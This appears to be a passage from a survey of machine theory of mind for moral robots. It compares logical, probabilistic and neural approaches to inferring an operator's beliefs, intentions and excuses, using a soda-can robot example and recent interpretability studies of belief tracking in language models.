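| Vanderelst and Winfield's robot | Destination and likely harm | Beliefs, consent, authority, complaints |

Some of these omissions would be easy to repair in principle. Polyscheme accepts any relation between people and things, so a programmer could add "the owner may forbid this" to the program's version of the real world and leave it out of the operator's version. The program would then represent a disagreement about who has authority over the tower, but it would still need to discover that disagreement. Checking where people were looking can reveal that someone missed a cookie being moved to another jar, but it can't reveal a disagreement over rights, which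 the robot would usually have to learn about from what people say.

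## Logical and probabilistic models of other minds

If the operator claims that the red tower is hers, the robot has to record what she would then believe about her rights and judge whether she is sincere. Formal logic is well suited to recording beliefs, since a formula can specify exactly who believes what about whose claim. Probability theory is better suited to judging sincerity, since the robot will seldom have conclusive evidence of it. In both approaches, the designer writes out the assumptions about other minds, so other people can inspect and dispute them.

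### Operators for mental states and obligations

Logicians describe mental states with operators, which are symbols that apply to an agent and a proposition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic named the deontic cognitive event calculus, where "deontic" means "concerned with duty". Its operators include:

- K(*a*, φ): agent *a* knows that φ
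- B(*a*, φ): *a* believes that φ
- D(*a*, φ): *a* desires that φ
- I(*a*, φ): *a* intends that φ
- O(*a*, *s*, φ): in situation *s*, *a* ought to make φ true

The full notation also includes the time, omitted here. Operators can nest because φ can be any formula. B(*operator*, B(*robot*, φ)) means that the operator believes the robot believes φ, which is a second-order attribution. B(*operator*, O(*robot*, *s*, φ)) represents what the operator thinks the robot ought to do, whether or not she is right.

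The soda-can robot's rule then looks like this:

*Rule* = ∀*x* (¬Owns(*operator*, *x*) → O(*robot*, *s*, ¬KnocksDown(*robot*, *x*)))

In words, for every tower *x*, if the operator does not own *x*, the robot ought not to knock it down. Briggs wanted the robot to establish three facts before treating a forbidden order as an intended wrong, and each becomes a short formula:

- The operator knows the rule: K(*operator*, *Rule*)
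- She knows what her command will do: K(*operator*, GoesStraight(*robot*) → KnocksDown(*robot*, *red*))
- She still wants the robot to carry it out: D(*operator*, GoesStraight(*robot*))

These formulas don't entail that she knows the order is forbidden. That also requires K(*operator*, ¬Owns(*operator*, *red*)), which is false if she thinks the owner gave her the tower. The formulas also don't entail that she intends the tower to fall. She may accept the damage as a side effect of getting the robot to the far wall. To represent her as aiming at the damage, the robot would need I(*operator*, KnocksDown(*robot*, *red*)).

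These operators also need their own rules of inference. In ordinary logic, you can swap two expressions that refer to the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of an agent who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. A program that treats "knows" as an ordinary relation will replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", infer that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, and so derive a contradiction.

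The soda-can robot could make the same error about a person. Suppose the operator knows that the robot will hit the tower in front of it. That tower is the red one, but in bad light she may mistake it for the green one. A robot that swaps the two descriptions will conclude that she knows it will hit the red tower. If its logic blocks the swap inside K and B, the robot can represent her mistake, which a model based on registration could not.

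### Updating beliefs after an event that only some people see

A belief operator needs a definition of when an agent believes something and how events change the agent's beliefs. One common account uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. For each agent, the model has arrows from every world to the worlds the agent would consider possible there. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible.

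Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, uses an extension called dynamic epistemic logic, or DEL, to update such a model. He represents an event much as he represents a situation, with arrows from what really happened to what each agent thinks may have happened. The method can handle the secret sale of the red tower, which the robot has on record and the operator hasn't heard about:

1. Before the sale there is one world, *w*, in which the operator owns the tower. She and the robot both consider only *w* possible.
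2. The event model contains two events, *sale* and *nothing*. The sale really happens and ends her ownership. The robot knows this, but she thinks that nothing happened. If nothing had happened, both of them would have known that.
3. The program pairs each world with each event that could occur in it. In (*w*, *sale*) she no longer owns the tower, and in (*w*, *nothing*) she still does.
4. The program draws an agent's arrow between two pairs only if that agent has an arrow between the worlds and also between the events. From (*w*, *sale*), which is now the actual world, the robot's arrow leads back to the same world. The operator's arrow leads to (*w*, *nothing*).

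The operator therefore falsely believes that she owns the tower. The robot's only arrow from (*w*, *nothing*) leads back to (*w*, *nothing*), so she also believes that the robot believes the tower is hers, and she will be baffled when it refuses her order. The robot can work this out from the same diagram, and it can follow further arrows to work out beliefs about beliefs at any depth.

Bolander first formalised the Sally–Anne story with events of this kind, but the event in which Anne moves the marble already contained the information that Sally doesn't see it. The program would therefore attribute a false belief to Sally even if she stayed in the room. He corrected this by adding propositions of the form "agent *i* sees agent *j*" to the worlds and making the arrows between events depend on them. The same description of Anne's action then works whether Sally is present or not. With *n*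 agents, this description needs only two events, while an ordinary event model of the same generality needs 2^(*n*−1) + 1, which is 513 for ten agents.

*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes the system running on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two cameras followed people as they moved coloured cubes between lidded boxes and entered or left the room. The robot translated what it saw into actions, updated its model and answered questions such as "Where does A believe the red cube is?" Fifty people who had never met the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 trials, and the robot identified their false beliefs every time. However, the experimenters asked participants to repeat any action the cameras missed, which happened at least once in most trials. The result is therefore better evidence for the robot's reasoning than for its reliability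 in an ordinary room.

The robot also passed a new second-order test. Dissing and Bolander had designed the test on paper and had not programmed the robot for it. A leaves the room, and B moves the cube from box 1 to box 2 and then leaves too. C moves it back to box 1. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. When asked where A believed that B believed the cube was, the robot answered "in box 1".

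Dissing and Bolander used these attributions to decide when the robot should speak. If a person says she has come for a certain cube, the robot tells her which box it is in only if she doesn't already believe it is there, because people find it annoying to hear what they already know. The robot also treats a hand reaching towards a box as a sign that the person intends to take something from it, and warns her if the cube she expects there is gone. In the later paper *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot uses such models to plan actions that fit in with a person's without an agreed plan.

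These robots still can't model a person correcting a false belief, which every conversation about an excuse requires. Suppose the robot tells the operator about the sale. In standard DEL, a truthful announcement deletes all the worlds in which it is false. Those were the only worlds she considered possible, so she is left with none. Because the model counts her as believing whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, it now represents her as believing everything, including both that she owns the tower and that she doesn't. Dissing and Bolander suggest using a plausibility model instead, which ranks worlds from more to less plausible. From the start, her ranking would include the world in which somebody sold the tower, near the bottom, and that world would move up when she heard the news.

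### The cognitive calculus and obligation

Bolander's version of DEL has no operator for obligation, but the calculus of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord does. Instead of using possible worlds, their calculus defines each operator by rules about what a program may infer from it. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), for example, uses rules for inferring what a person knows from what they perceive, and what they believe from what they know. Another operator records what one agent has told another, so the robot could represent the fact that someone has phoned the operator about the sale.

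The obligation operator includes a situation because logics with a plain "ought" are known to produce contradictions. A typical difficulty is a duty that arises from breaching another. For example, the robot ought to leave the red tower standing, but if it knocks the tower down, it ought to apologise. Including the situation lets the designer specify that the duty to apologise applies when the tower has already fallen.

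Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the calculus to automate the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions that do both good and harm. In their version, an agent may perform such an action if it is not forbidden, the good outweighs the harm by a set amount, the agent intends some of the good and none of the harm, and the harm is not a means to the good. They tested this version on two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. The program classified switching the trolley to a side track, where it would kill one person, as permissible. It classified pushing that person in front of the trolley as impermissible, because his death would be a means of stopping it. Each case needed fewer than 40 background formulas and took about a second to simulate.

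Applying the doctrine requires knowing an agent's intentions, which its behaviour may not reveal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other satisfies the doctrine. They conclude that a program can check whether a machine satisfies the doctrine only if the machine makes its intentions and prohibitions available. The robot cannot inspect the operator's intentions in this way, so it needs another method to find out what they are before the calculus can reason from them.

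One of the calculus's rules would be misleading if a robot applied it to other people. In the trolley simulation, the program infers that an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if the agent knows it is in a certain situation, believes it has the obligation there, and really has it. This is sensible for the robot's own decisions, but a robot that applied the rule to an operator who knows she ought to spare the red tower would infer that she intends to spare it, which rules out deliberate wrongdoing. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, mention that researchers have also used the calculus to model akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do, which a robot would need to model too if it had to judge other people.

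The obligation operator also has no place for the person to whom the agent owes the duty. A robot that follows O(*robot*, *s*, ¬KnocksDown(*robot*, *red*)) is like Darwall's scrupulous rule-follower, who is not accountable to anyone. The calculus is easy to extend, though, because it allows any new operator that has suitable rules of inference. A designer could add an obligation operator with a place for the tower's owner, and a rule that the obligation lapses if the owner waives it.

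### Believing everything that follows

Possible-worlds models misrepresent forgetful people because they treat a person as believing every logical consequence of what she believes. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. If the operator believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ, both are true in every world she considers possible. ψ is then true in all of those worlds too, so the model represents her as believing ψ.

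Suppose the operator knows that the red tower is straight ahead of the robot, that the robot is about to go straight, and that towers fall over when robots hit them. It follows that the tower will fall, so on this model she knows that too. In Briggs's sample conversation, the operator says "Oh, right" when the robot points this out. She probably knew each fact but hadn't put them together. The model can't represent that, so a robot using it would treat her oversight as a deliberate wrong.

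Logicians have proposed several remedies. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern distinguished implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from what the agent believes, from explicit beliefs, which include only those the agent is aware of. On their approach, the operator implicitly believes that the tower will fall but isn't aware of it until the robot objects. The objection changes her explicit beliefs without giving her any new information about the room.

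Another remedy adds impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic can fail. She could then consider it possible that the robot drives straight through the tower's position and leaves the tower standing. This can represent almost any oversight, but the logic doesn't determine which impossibilities a particular person might fail to notice, so the designer has to decide.

Kurt Konolige represented an agent's beliefs as a list of sentences, together with a possibly incomplete set of rules for drawing conclusions from them. A robot could use this to judge whether the operator was likely to have reached the conclusion in the two seconds before she spoke. The approach fits the cognitive calculus well because the calculus already defines belief by rules of inference. But even without possible worlds, logical omniscience returns if the designer includes a rule that people believe whatever their beliefs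 entail.

All three remedies depend on facts about what people tend to miss, and an architecture such as ACT-R could help to estimate these. The robot may also benefit from keeping the idealised model alongside the realistic one, because the idealised model shows what the operator could have worked out from her beliefs, at least if the reasoning is short. If she could easily have seen that the tower would fall and didn't, she may be careless without being malicious, and the robot needs both models to distinguish carelessness from malice.

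### Bayes' rule and the operator's apology

A robot that uses the logics described so far represents the operator as either believing something or not. Belkaid and Sabouret (2014), in *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents*, allow for degrees of belief. They designed a virtual interviewer to help unemployed young people practise for job interviews. An agent in their logic believes φ to degree 0.3 if φ is true in 30 per cent of the worlds it considers possible.

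Their agents also respond to requests according to social standing. If someone dominates an agent, the agent adopts the intention to do what that person asks. This rule may well describe how nervous candidates behave, but it covers only what Darwall calls de facto authority.

Counting worlds gives each of them equal weight. Probability theory lets the robot weight them by how likely they are, and provides a rule for changing the weights when someone acts. Let *m* be a mental state that the other person might have, and *a* the action that the robot observes. By Bayes' rule,

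P(*m* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *m*) × P(*m*).

P(*m*) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to the mental state before the action. P(*a* | *m*) is the likelihood, the probability that someone in that state would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get P(*m* | *a*), the robot multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each mental state, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

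The robot needs a theory of how people act to supply the likelihoods. A common choice is a noisy-rational rule, on which people usually do what serves their aims best but sometimes don't:

P(*a* | *m*) = exp(*βU*(*a*, *m*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*a′*, *m*)).

Here *U*(*a*, *m*) measures how well action *a* serves someone in mental state *m*, given her beliefs, and the sum covers all her available actions *a′*. The number β controls how consistently people choose the better option. They choose at random when β is 0 and almost always choose the best option when it is very large.

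Suppose the robot has objected that going straight will knock down the red tower. The operator either knowingly wants to do wrong or has made a mistake, and she responds by either apologising or insisting. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| | Knowingly wants the wrong | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood of an apology | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood of insisting | 0.9 | 0.2 |

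If she apologises, the products are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The probability that she knowingly wanted the wrong is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5 per cent. If she insists, the products are 0.27 and 0.14, and the probability rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66 per cent.

Briggs's paranoid sceptic, GI/PS-1, would have judged her guilty the first time she gave a forbidden order. This robot still assigns a one-in-three probability to her innocence after she has insisted. That is too much doubt for it to accuse her, but it can refuse to move without being sure she is guilty.

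The answer depends heavily on the prior and on β. With a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same insistence gives only a 33 per cent probability of wrongdoing. A robot that took its prior from the record of other operators could therefore blame one person and excuse another for the same words. If β is 1, the likelihoods in the table imply that a wrongdoer values insisting about 2.2 units more than apologising, while someone who is mistaken values apologising about 1.4 units more than insisting. If the robot doubles β and keeps these values, it expects people to act on them more strictly, and insistence raises the probability of wrongdoing from 0.3 to about 88 per cent.

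The "Mistaken" column also combines people who would react differently. An operator who mixed up the towers will probably apologise, but one who believes that the owner gave her the red tower will insist as firmly as a wrongdoer. If she and a wrongdoer would each insist with probability 0.9, hearing an operator insist doesn't change the odds between the two. Repeating the objection wouldn't help to tell them apart, but asking who gave her the tower might.

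### The food-truck experiment

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people understand one another by reversing the process of planning. A planner chooses actions based on beliefs and desires, so an observer can infer from someone's actions the beliefs and desires that would make those actions sensible. The observer assumes that other people plan approximately rationally, given what they believe about the world.

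*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) extended the idea to belief and desire together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017) extended it to perception as well. In the experiments, participants watched somebody walk to lunch on a simple map of a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks might be there, but the campus had only two parking spots, in opposite corners. A building blocked the walker's view, and the map shaded the areas the walker couldn't see. After watching a single path, participants rated how much the walker wanted each kind of food and what the walker had believed about the trucks.

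Suppose the walker starts near the Korean truck, goes past it and looks round the building. The Lebanese truck is parked there, and the walker turns back to the Korean one. The walker's favourite is probably Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck on the map. The detour would have been a waste of effort unless the walker preferred another food to Korean and thought it might be round the corner. The walker turned back after seeing the Lebanese truck, so that food wasn't Lebanese.

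The model reaches this conclusion by treating the walker's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard description of someone who has to act without seeing everything that matters. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent can observe, and what the agent gains or loses. Because the agent can't see the whole state, it has a probability *b*(*s*) for each state *s*. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new probability of a state *s′* is

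*b′*(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the states the agent might have been in before. When the walker looks round the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, this drives the probability of a Mexican truck in that spot to nearly zero.

For each combination of food preferences and starting beliefs, the model calculates how likely a noisy-rational walker would be to take each step of the path. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given the path. Baker and colleagues found that the model's estimates closely matched people's average ratings of both desires and beliefs. The full model matched the ratings better than versions with parts removed, such as one in which the walker knows from the start where every truck is, and better than simple rules based on the walker's movements.

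The comparison with the reduced models is the most useful part for a moral agent. An observer that assumes everyone knows the facts can't explain the detour, so it gets both the walker's desires and beliefs wrong. A robot that assumes its operator knows everything it knows risks the same error.

However, a good match with people's ratings doesn't show that the ratings were correct, because the model might reproduce the participants' mistakes. In addition, the walkers were drawings whose paths the experimenters chose, and the list of possible desires was short and complete. The operator might want almost anything, but Bayes' rule can only assign probability to explanations that the designer or another part of the system has listed. Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest these explanations.

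Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, add that people have limited information, mental capacity and time, and that current models don't account for these limits properly. The noisy-rational rule treats all departures from the best choice as random mistakes. But an operator who is angry, tired or frightened makes mistakes in a particular direction, and a robot that ignores this may mistake the effects of a temporary state for a settled intention.

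### Models inside models

The worked example assumes that the operator's reply reveals her state of mind and isn't meant to influence the robot. An operator who knows how the robot reasons can exploit this. She can give the forbidden order and, when the robot objects, gain its trust with a two-word apology. To allow for this, the robot has to model her as someone who has a model of the robot.

In *interactive* POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, an agent is uncertain about both the state of the world and the models that other agents might be using. Those models can contain models of the first agent, and so on down to a chosen depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats other agents as part of the environment and does not model what they think.

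Suppose a robot that takes apologies at face value puts the probability of wrongdoing at 5 per cent. A more sophisticated robot considers an operator who expects this. She would apologise even if she wanted the tower down, perhaps with probability 0.8, the same as someone who had made an honest mistake. Her apology then gives no information, so the probability of wrongdoing stays at 30 per cent. But a robot that always reasons this way can never learn from a sincere apology, so it should allow for both operators who would exploit its trust and operators who wouldn't.

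PsychSim, a platform for simulating social interaction, works on similar principles. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes how each agent has a POMDP for itself and further POMDPs for the other agents. An agent predicts the others' actions by simulating them with its own planning procedure. To explain an action, it compares how likely the action would be under each candidate model, and it revises these models as evidence comes in, which is closer to theory-theory.

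Each extra order of attribution multiplies the number of planning problems the robot must solve. If the robot considers five models of the operator, it has five problems to solve. If each of those models contains five models of the robot, that adds 25 problems, and another order adds 125, making 155 in all. With *k* orders and *m* candidates at each, the deepest order contains *m*^*k* problems, and every further person in the room increases the number. Each problem also takes a lot of computation, because a planner has to look several steps ahead and allow for what it might observe at every step.

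PsychSim reduces computation by making an agent's models of other agents simpler than the agent's own. These models leave out variables that hardly affect what the agent gains or loses, and they use a noisy choice rule so that the missing details matter less. For routine exchanges, PsychSim can give a modeled agent a fixed policy instead of planning its actions, such as returning whatever treatment it last received. The moral risk is that the simplified models will omit the owner's peace of mind if the robot gains nothing from it.

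Gurney and colleagues also report that people playing strategic games generally don't reason much beyond two steps. A robot may therefore need only two or three orders of attribution in most conversations. But a step of strategy in a game isn't quite the same as an order of attribution, and a faked excuse already involves three nested mental states, even if the person faking it learned the trick by habit.

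PsychSim's assumption that everybody is pursuing a goal can also mislead its agents. Even if someone's behaviour is random, a PsychSim agent will find the goals that fit it best. A robot built this way would look for a motive when the operator was just pressing buttons to find out what each one did.

### Comparing the two approaches

Logic handles uncertainty poorly when a conclusion depends on several uncertain premises. If the robot is 90 per cent sure of each of four independent premises about the operator, it should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true. A program that accepts each premise as a fact will treat her guilt as proven. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their version of the calculus cannot handle uncertainty, and *Strength Factors* (2017) adds an uncertainty system to the same family of logics. Probabilistic models represent uncertainty from the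 outset, but their numbers can look more trustworthy than they are because somebody has to choose the priors.

A proof has an advantage when the robot has to explain its judgment. The robot can list its premises, for instance that the operator knew the rule, knew whose tower it was and knew that it would fall, and she can reply that one of them is false. She can't easily dispute a probability of 66 per cent given on its own. But a Bayesian robot could also report which explanations it compared and which of her actions counted most against her, and she could then point out an explanation it had left out.

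The two approaches differ most over norms. In the cognitive calculus, a formula can represent an obligation, somebody's belief about it, or a mistake about who has it. In a standard POMDP, norms can enter only as gains and losses. A designer can attach a heavy loss to knocking down the red tower, and the robot will then avoid it, or expect other people to. But the model treats a fine for wrongdoing like a fee for a service, so it can't represent that a person who breaks the rule has done wrong or that others have grounds to complain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that gains and losses don't determine intentions. Most people place a high value on winning a million dollars, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach.

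Both approaches are computationally demanding. In Dissing and Bolander's update rule, each action makes two copies of every world, so ten actions could turn one world into 1,024. In practice, many of the copies are unreachable and the program discards them. Their second-order test took ten actions, and they could draw the result with four worlds. Higher orders of attribution add little computation here, because answering a question about a more deeply nested belief only requires following more arrows. The cognitive calculus is more expressive, but no procedure can settle every question in it in finite time, which is already true of the first-order logic it contains. Probabilistic planners can always give an approximate answer, but they slow down sharply with each order.

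A designer can combine logical and probabilistic models by writing each explanation of the operator's behaviour as a set of formulas and using Bayes' rule to weigh the sets. One set might contain "she believes that the owner gave her the red tower", and another "she knows that it is his". The robot's record of claims is separate from this weighing. After the operator has insisted, the robot is 66 per cent confident that she means to do wrong, but the owner's claim doesn't depend on that figure. The robot should refuse to move until it learns that the owner has waived his claim or given her the tower, and it should ask her when he did so.

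## What neural networks represent of other agents' minds

A designer who models other minds with formulas or probabilities has to decide in advance which mental states the program can attribute. A neural network can instead learn to model other agents from examples. The learned model consists of lists of numbers that nobody has labelled as beliefs or desires, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what the numbers represent and whether those representations affect the network's behaviour.

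### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example built at DeepMind. The network, ToMnet, observes artificial agents moving around a small grid with walls and coloured objects, and learns to predict what they will do. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model assumes that people plan roughly rationally, but ToMnet has to learn from many agents how agents tend to behave, and then adjust quickly to each new one.

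ToMnet consists of three smaller networks:

- The character network takes recordings of the agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result, *e*_char, summarises what this agent is generally like.
- The mental-state network takes *e*_char and the agent's moves so far in the current episode. It produces a second list, *e*_mental.
- The prediction network takes both lists and the current grid. It outputs the probability of each next move, the object the agent will probably end up with, and the squares it will probably visit.

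Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three networks together, and only to make accurate predictions. The basic training does not require *e*_mental to represent beliefs.

In one experiment, researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents of three kinds: blind agents, sighted agents without memory, and sighted agents with memory. When tested on 120 new agents, ToMnet could identify an agent's kind from a few past episodes. When the researchers limited how much information *e*_char could carry, ToMnet also divided the sighted agents without memory into two previously unknown groups, one that explored by keeping to the wall on the left and one that kept to the wall on the right.

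In Rabinowitz and colleagues' false-belief test, which Nguyen and Gonzalez later adapted, an agent that doesn't see the objects being swapped goes back to where its favourite used to be. ToMnet receives the whole grid, including the swap, so it has to separate the information available to the agent from its own input. It predicted the agents' mistakes fairly well, although it treated the limit of their vision as less sharp than it was and overestimated how much distant swaps affected them.

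A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) casts doubt on such results. In its experiments, a related network, ToMnet-N, also made accurate predictions, but the paper attributes them mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which showed false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original result, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got much the same one after removing every swap from ToMnet's training. However, a simpler rule might explain both results. In these grids, an agent's next move depends mostly on what is near it and where it was already going. A network that had learned only this would correctly predict that distant swaps make no immediate difference, without representing what the agent believes.

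Another version of ToMnet predicts beliefs explicitly. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. This requires a large supply of honest reports. Artificial agents can provide them, but the operator in the soda-can room might not. If she lied about what she had believed, a robot trained on her reports would learn the lies along with her honest mistakes. Rabinowitz and colleagues add that no observer could predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world, so a practical system would need to work out particular beliefs as needed.

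Mao and colleagues describe two later versions of the network. ToMnet+ infers a social network from agents' interactions, and Trait-ToM represents an agent's behaviour with rapidly adjustable connection weights instead of a list of numbers.

### Decoding a belief and showing that it matters

Large language models learn to predict text without needing a built-in module for other minds. But keeping track of what a character believes would help a model continue a story about her. It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it does this, because its training data may include many versions of the same story with different names.

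Researchers can look inside a language model for evidence that it represents other agents' minds. The model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers at each point are called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a fact from the activations, such as whether a character believes that a cup is full.

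A successful probe shows that the information is in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating successful decoding, which shows an association, as evidence that the information controls the output. To show control, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the input fixed, then check whether the output changes as expected.

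The difference between representing a belief and using it matters for an agent that blames people. Suppose a probe can decode from a robot's activations that the operator hasn't heard about the sale of the red tower. The robot's decision to accuse her might still depend only on her tone of voice, in which case the probe result alone would make the robot look fairer than it is.

### The character's belief and the model's own view

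In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) combined probes with interventions. In one of the stories they used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contained. They then trained probes to recover from each attention head whether the statement was true according to Noor and whether it was true according to an "oracle" who knows everything in the story.

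In Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, many heads carried information about the facts. For most heads, probes did no better than chance at identifying Noor's belief, but for a group in the middle layers, they identified it more than 80 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for Noor, false in fact". The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about what the character believed. Guessing between the two options would score about 50.

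| | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions of the story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B with intervention | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B with intervention | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing the activations in random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that the model uses the direction the probes found. Pushing them in that direction also had some effect on other tasks. Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

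The last column shows that Mistral became better at distinguishing people who knew from people who didn't, while DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones. The intervention therefore seems mostly to have made DeepSeek attribute mistakes more readily. A robot that changed in this way would excuse more people for acting on a mistaken belief, including some who knew what they were doing.

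Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle's view as the model's own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the result as evidence of a distinction between self and other. That interpretation may be too strong, because the oracle label records only what is true in the story, and a model could track that without having a view of its own. A more revealing test would use a character whose belief contradicts something the model learned in training.

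Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe experiments of this kind. Suppose James believes that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. A model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes and "New Jersey" when asked where the final was. Wang and colleagues report that GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open models all sometimes confuse what a person believes with what is true. A model that answers "Los Angeles" to the factual question makes the same kind of error as the gullible robot GI-1, although James isn't trying to deceive it.

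In Pythia-1B, a small model, different attention heads mattered for the two questions. Switching off one head reduced accuracy about other people's beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent but left factual accuracy at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads reduced factual accuracy from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy about other people's beliefs to 100 per cent, apparently because the model then gave James's answer to almost every question. Copies of the model published from throughout its training show that it learned to report other people's beliefs before it learned to answer factual questions without being swayed by them.

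These results need independent confirmation because they come from Mechanist, an automated research system in which AI agents proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and checked the conclusions. Pythia-1B is also tiny by current standards, and larger models may divide the computation differently.

### How a model looks up a character's belief

Finding the relevant heads doesn't explain how a model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model goes through roughly these steps:

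1. As it processes the story, it gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup next to the ID of the drink. This ties the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their IDs to the end of the text. It looks back for the place where the same IDs occur together, and retrieves the ID of the second drink.
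4. It uses this ID to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

It is a little like finding a book by looking up its shelf mark in a catalogue and then going to the shelf.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In one test, the answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The other story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from the other story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved that word in the run on the other story.

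Copying from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. That answer makes sense if those layers hold the ID for "first drink", since the first drink in the original story was beer. Memorising common answers would not explain this result.

They also added sentences stating whether one character could observe the other. When they replaced the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the contents of the object. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only if they replaced the activations for both the visibility sentence and the question. This would be expected if the model was looking back from the question to the visibility sentence in those layers. They could not establish exactly what information it retrieved.

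The evidence for this mechanism is strong within a narrow range of stories. Each main experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, with only two characters and two objects. The model was told whenever one character could see what the other did. In most of these stories, a character lacks knowledge rather than holding a false belief, although Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the false-belief stories that Zhu and colleagues used. A robot in a busy laboratory would have to follow more people without being told what each of them could see.

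A link between a person and an object's state that is updated when the person sees something resembles registration in Apperly and Butterfill's minimal model. But registration covers only what a person has encountered, and stories can also include direct statements of what somebody believes.

### Beliefs that someone reports

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared two ways a story can convey a character's belief to a model. The story can state the belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or leave the model to infer it from what Anna saw. For example, she might have watched Ben paint the cup blue but missed someone repainting it red.

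Steele and colleagues used a method that searches for a small part of the activations that controls the model's answer. If copying that part from a "red" story into a "blue" one changes the answer from blue to red, it probably carries the colour. In seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, asserted and derived beliefs shared much of the same storage, which they call a value slot. In the versions without instruction training, the part that controlled one kind of belief had 74 to 97 per cent of its usual effect on the other. Changing who Anna had seen reversed the derived belief in 99 per cent of cases and hardly affected the asserted one.

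This could help with the secret sale of the red tower, where registration and Polyscheme's line-of-sight checks miss what the operator learns by phone. A language model could treat "her partner told her about the sale" as another source of the same belief. In the experiments, however, a narrator always reported Anna's beliefs truthfully. The operator reports her own beliefs, so when she says she believes the tower is hers, the robot has to decide whether she means it before attributing that belief to her.

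The value slot does not mark whether the colour it holds is a belief or a fact. When Steele and colleagues changed the colour in the slot, the model's answers about reality changed almost as strongly as its answers about Anna's belief. A separate part of the activations, the router, is active at the question and determines whether the model retrieves the believed colour or the real one.

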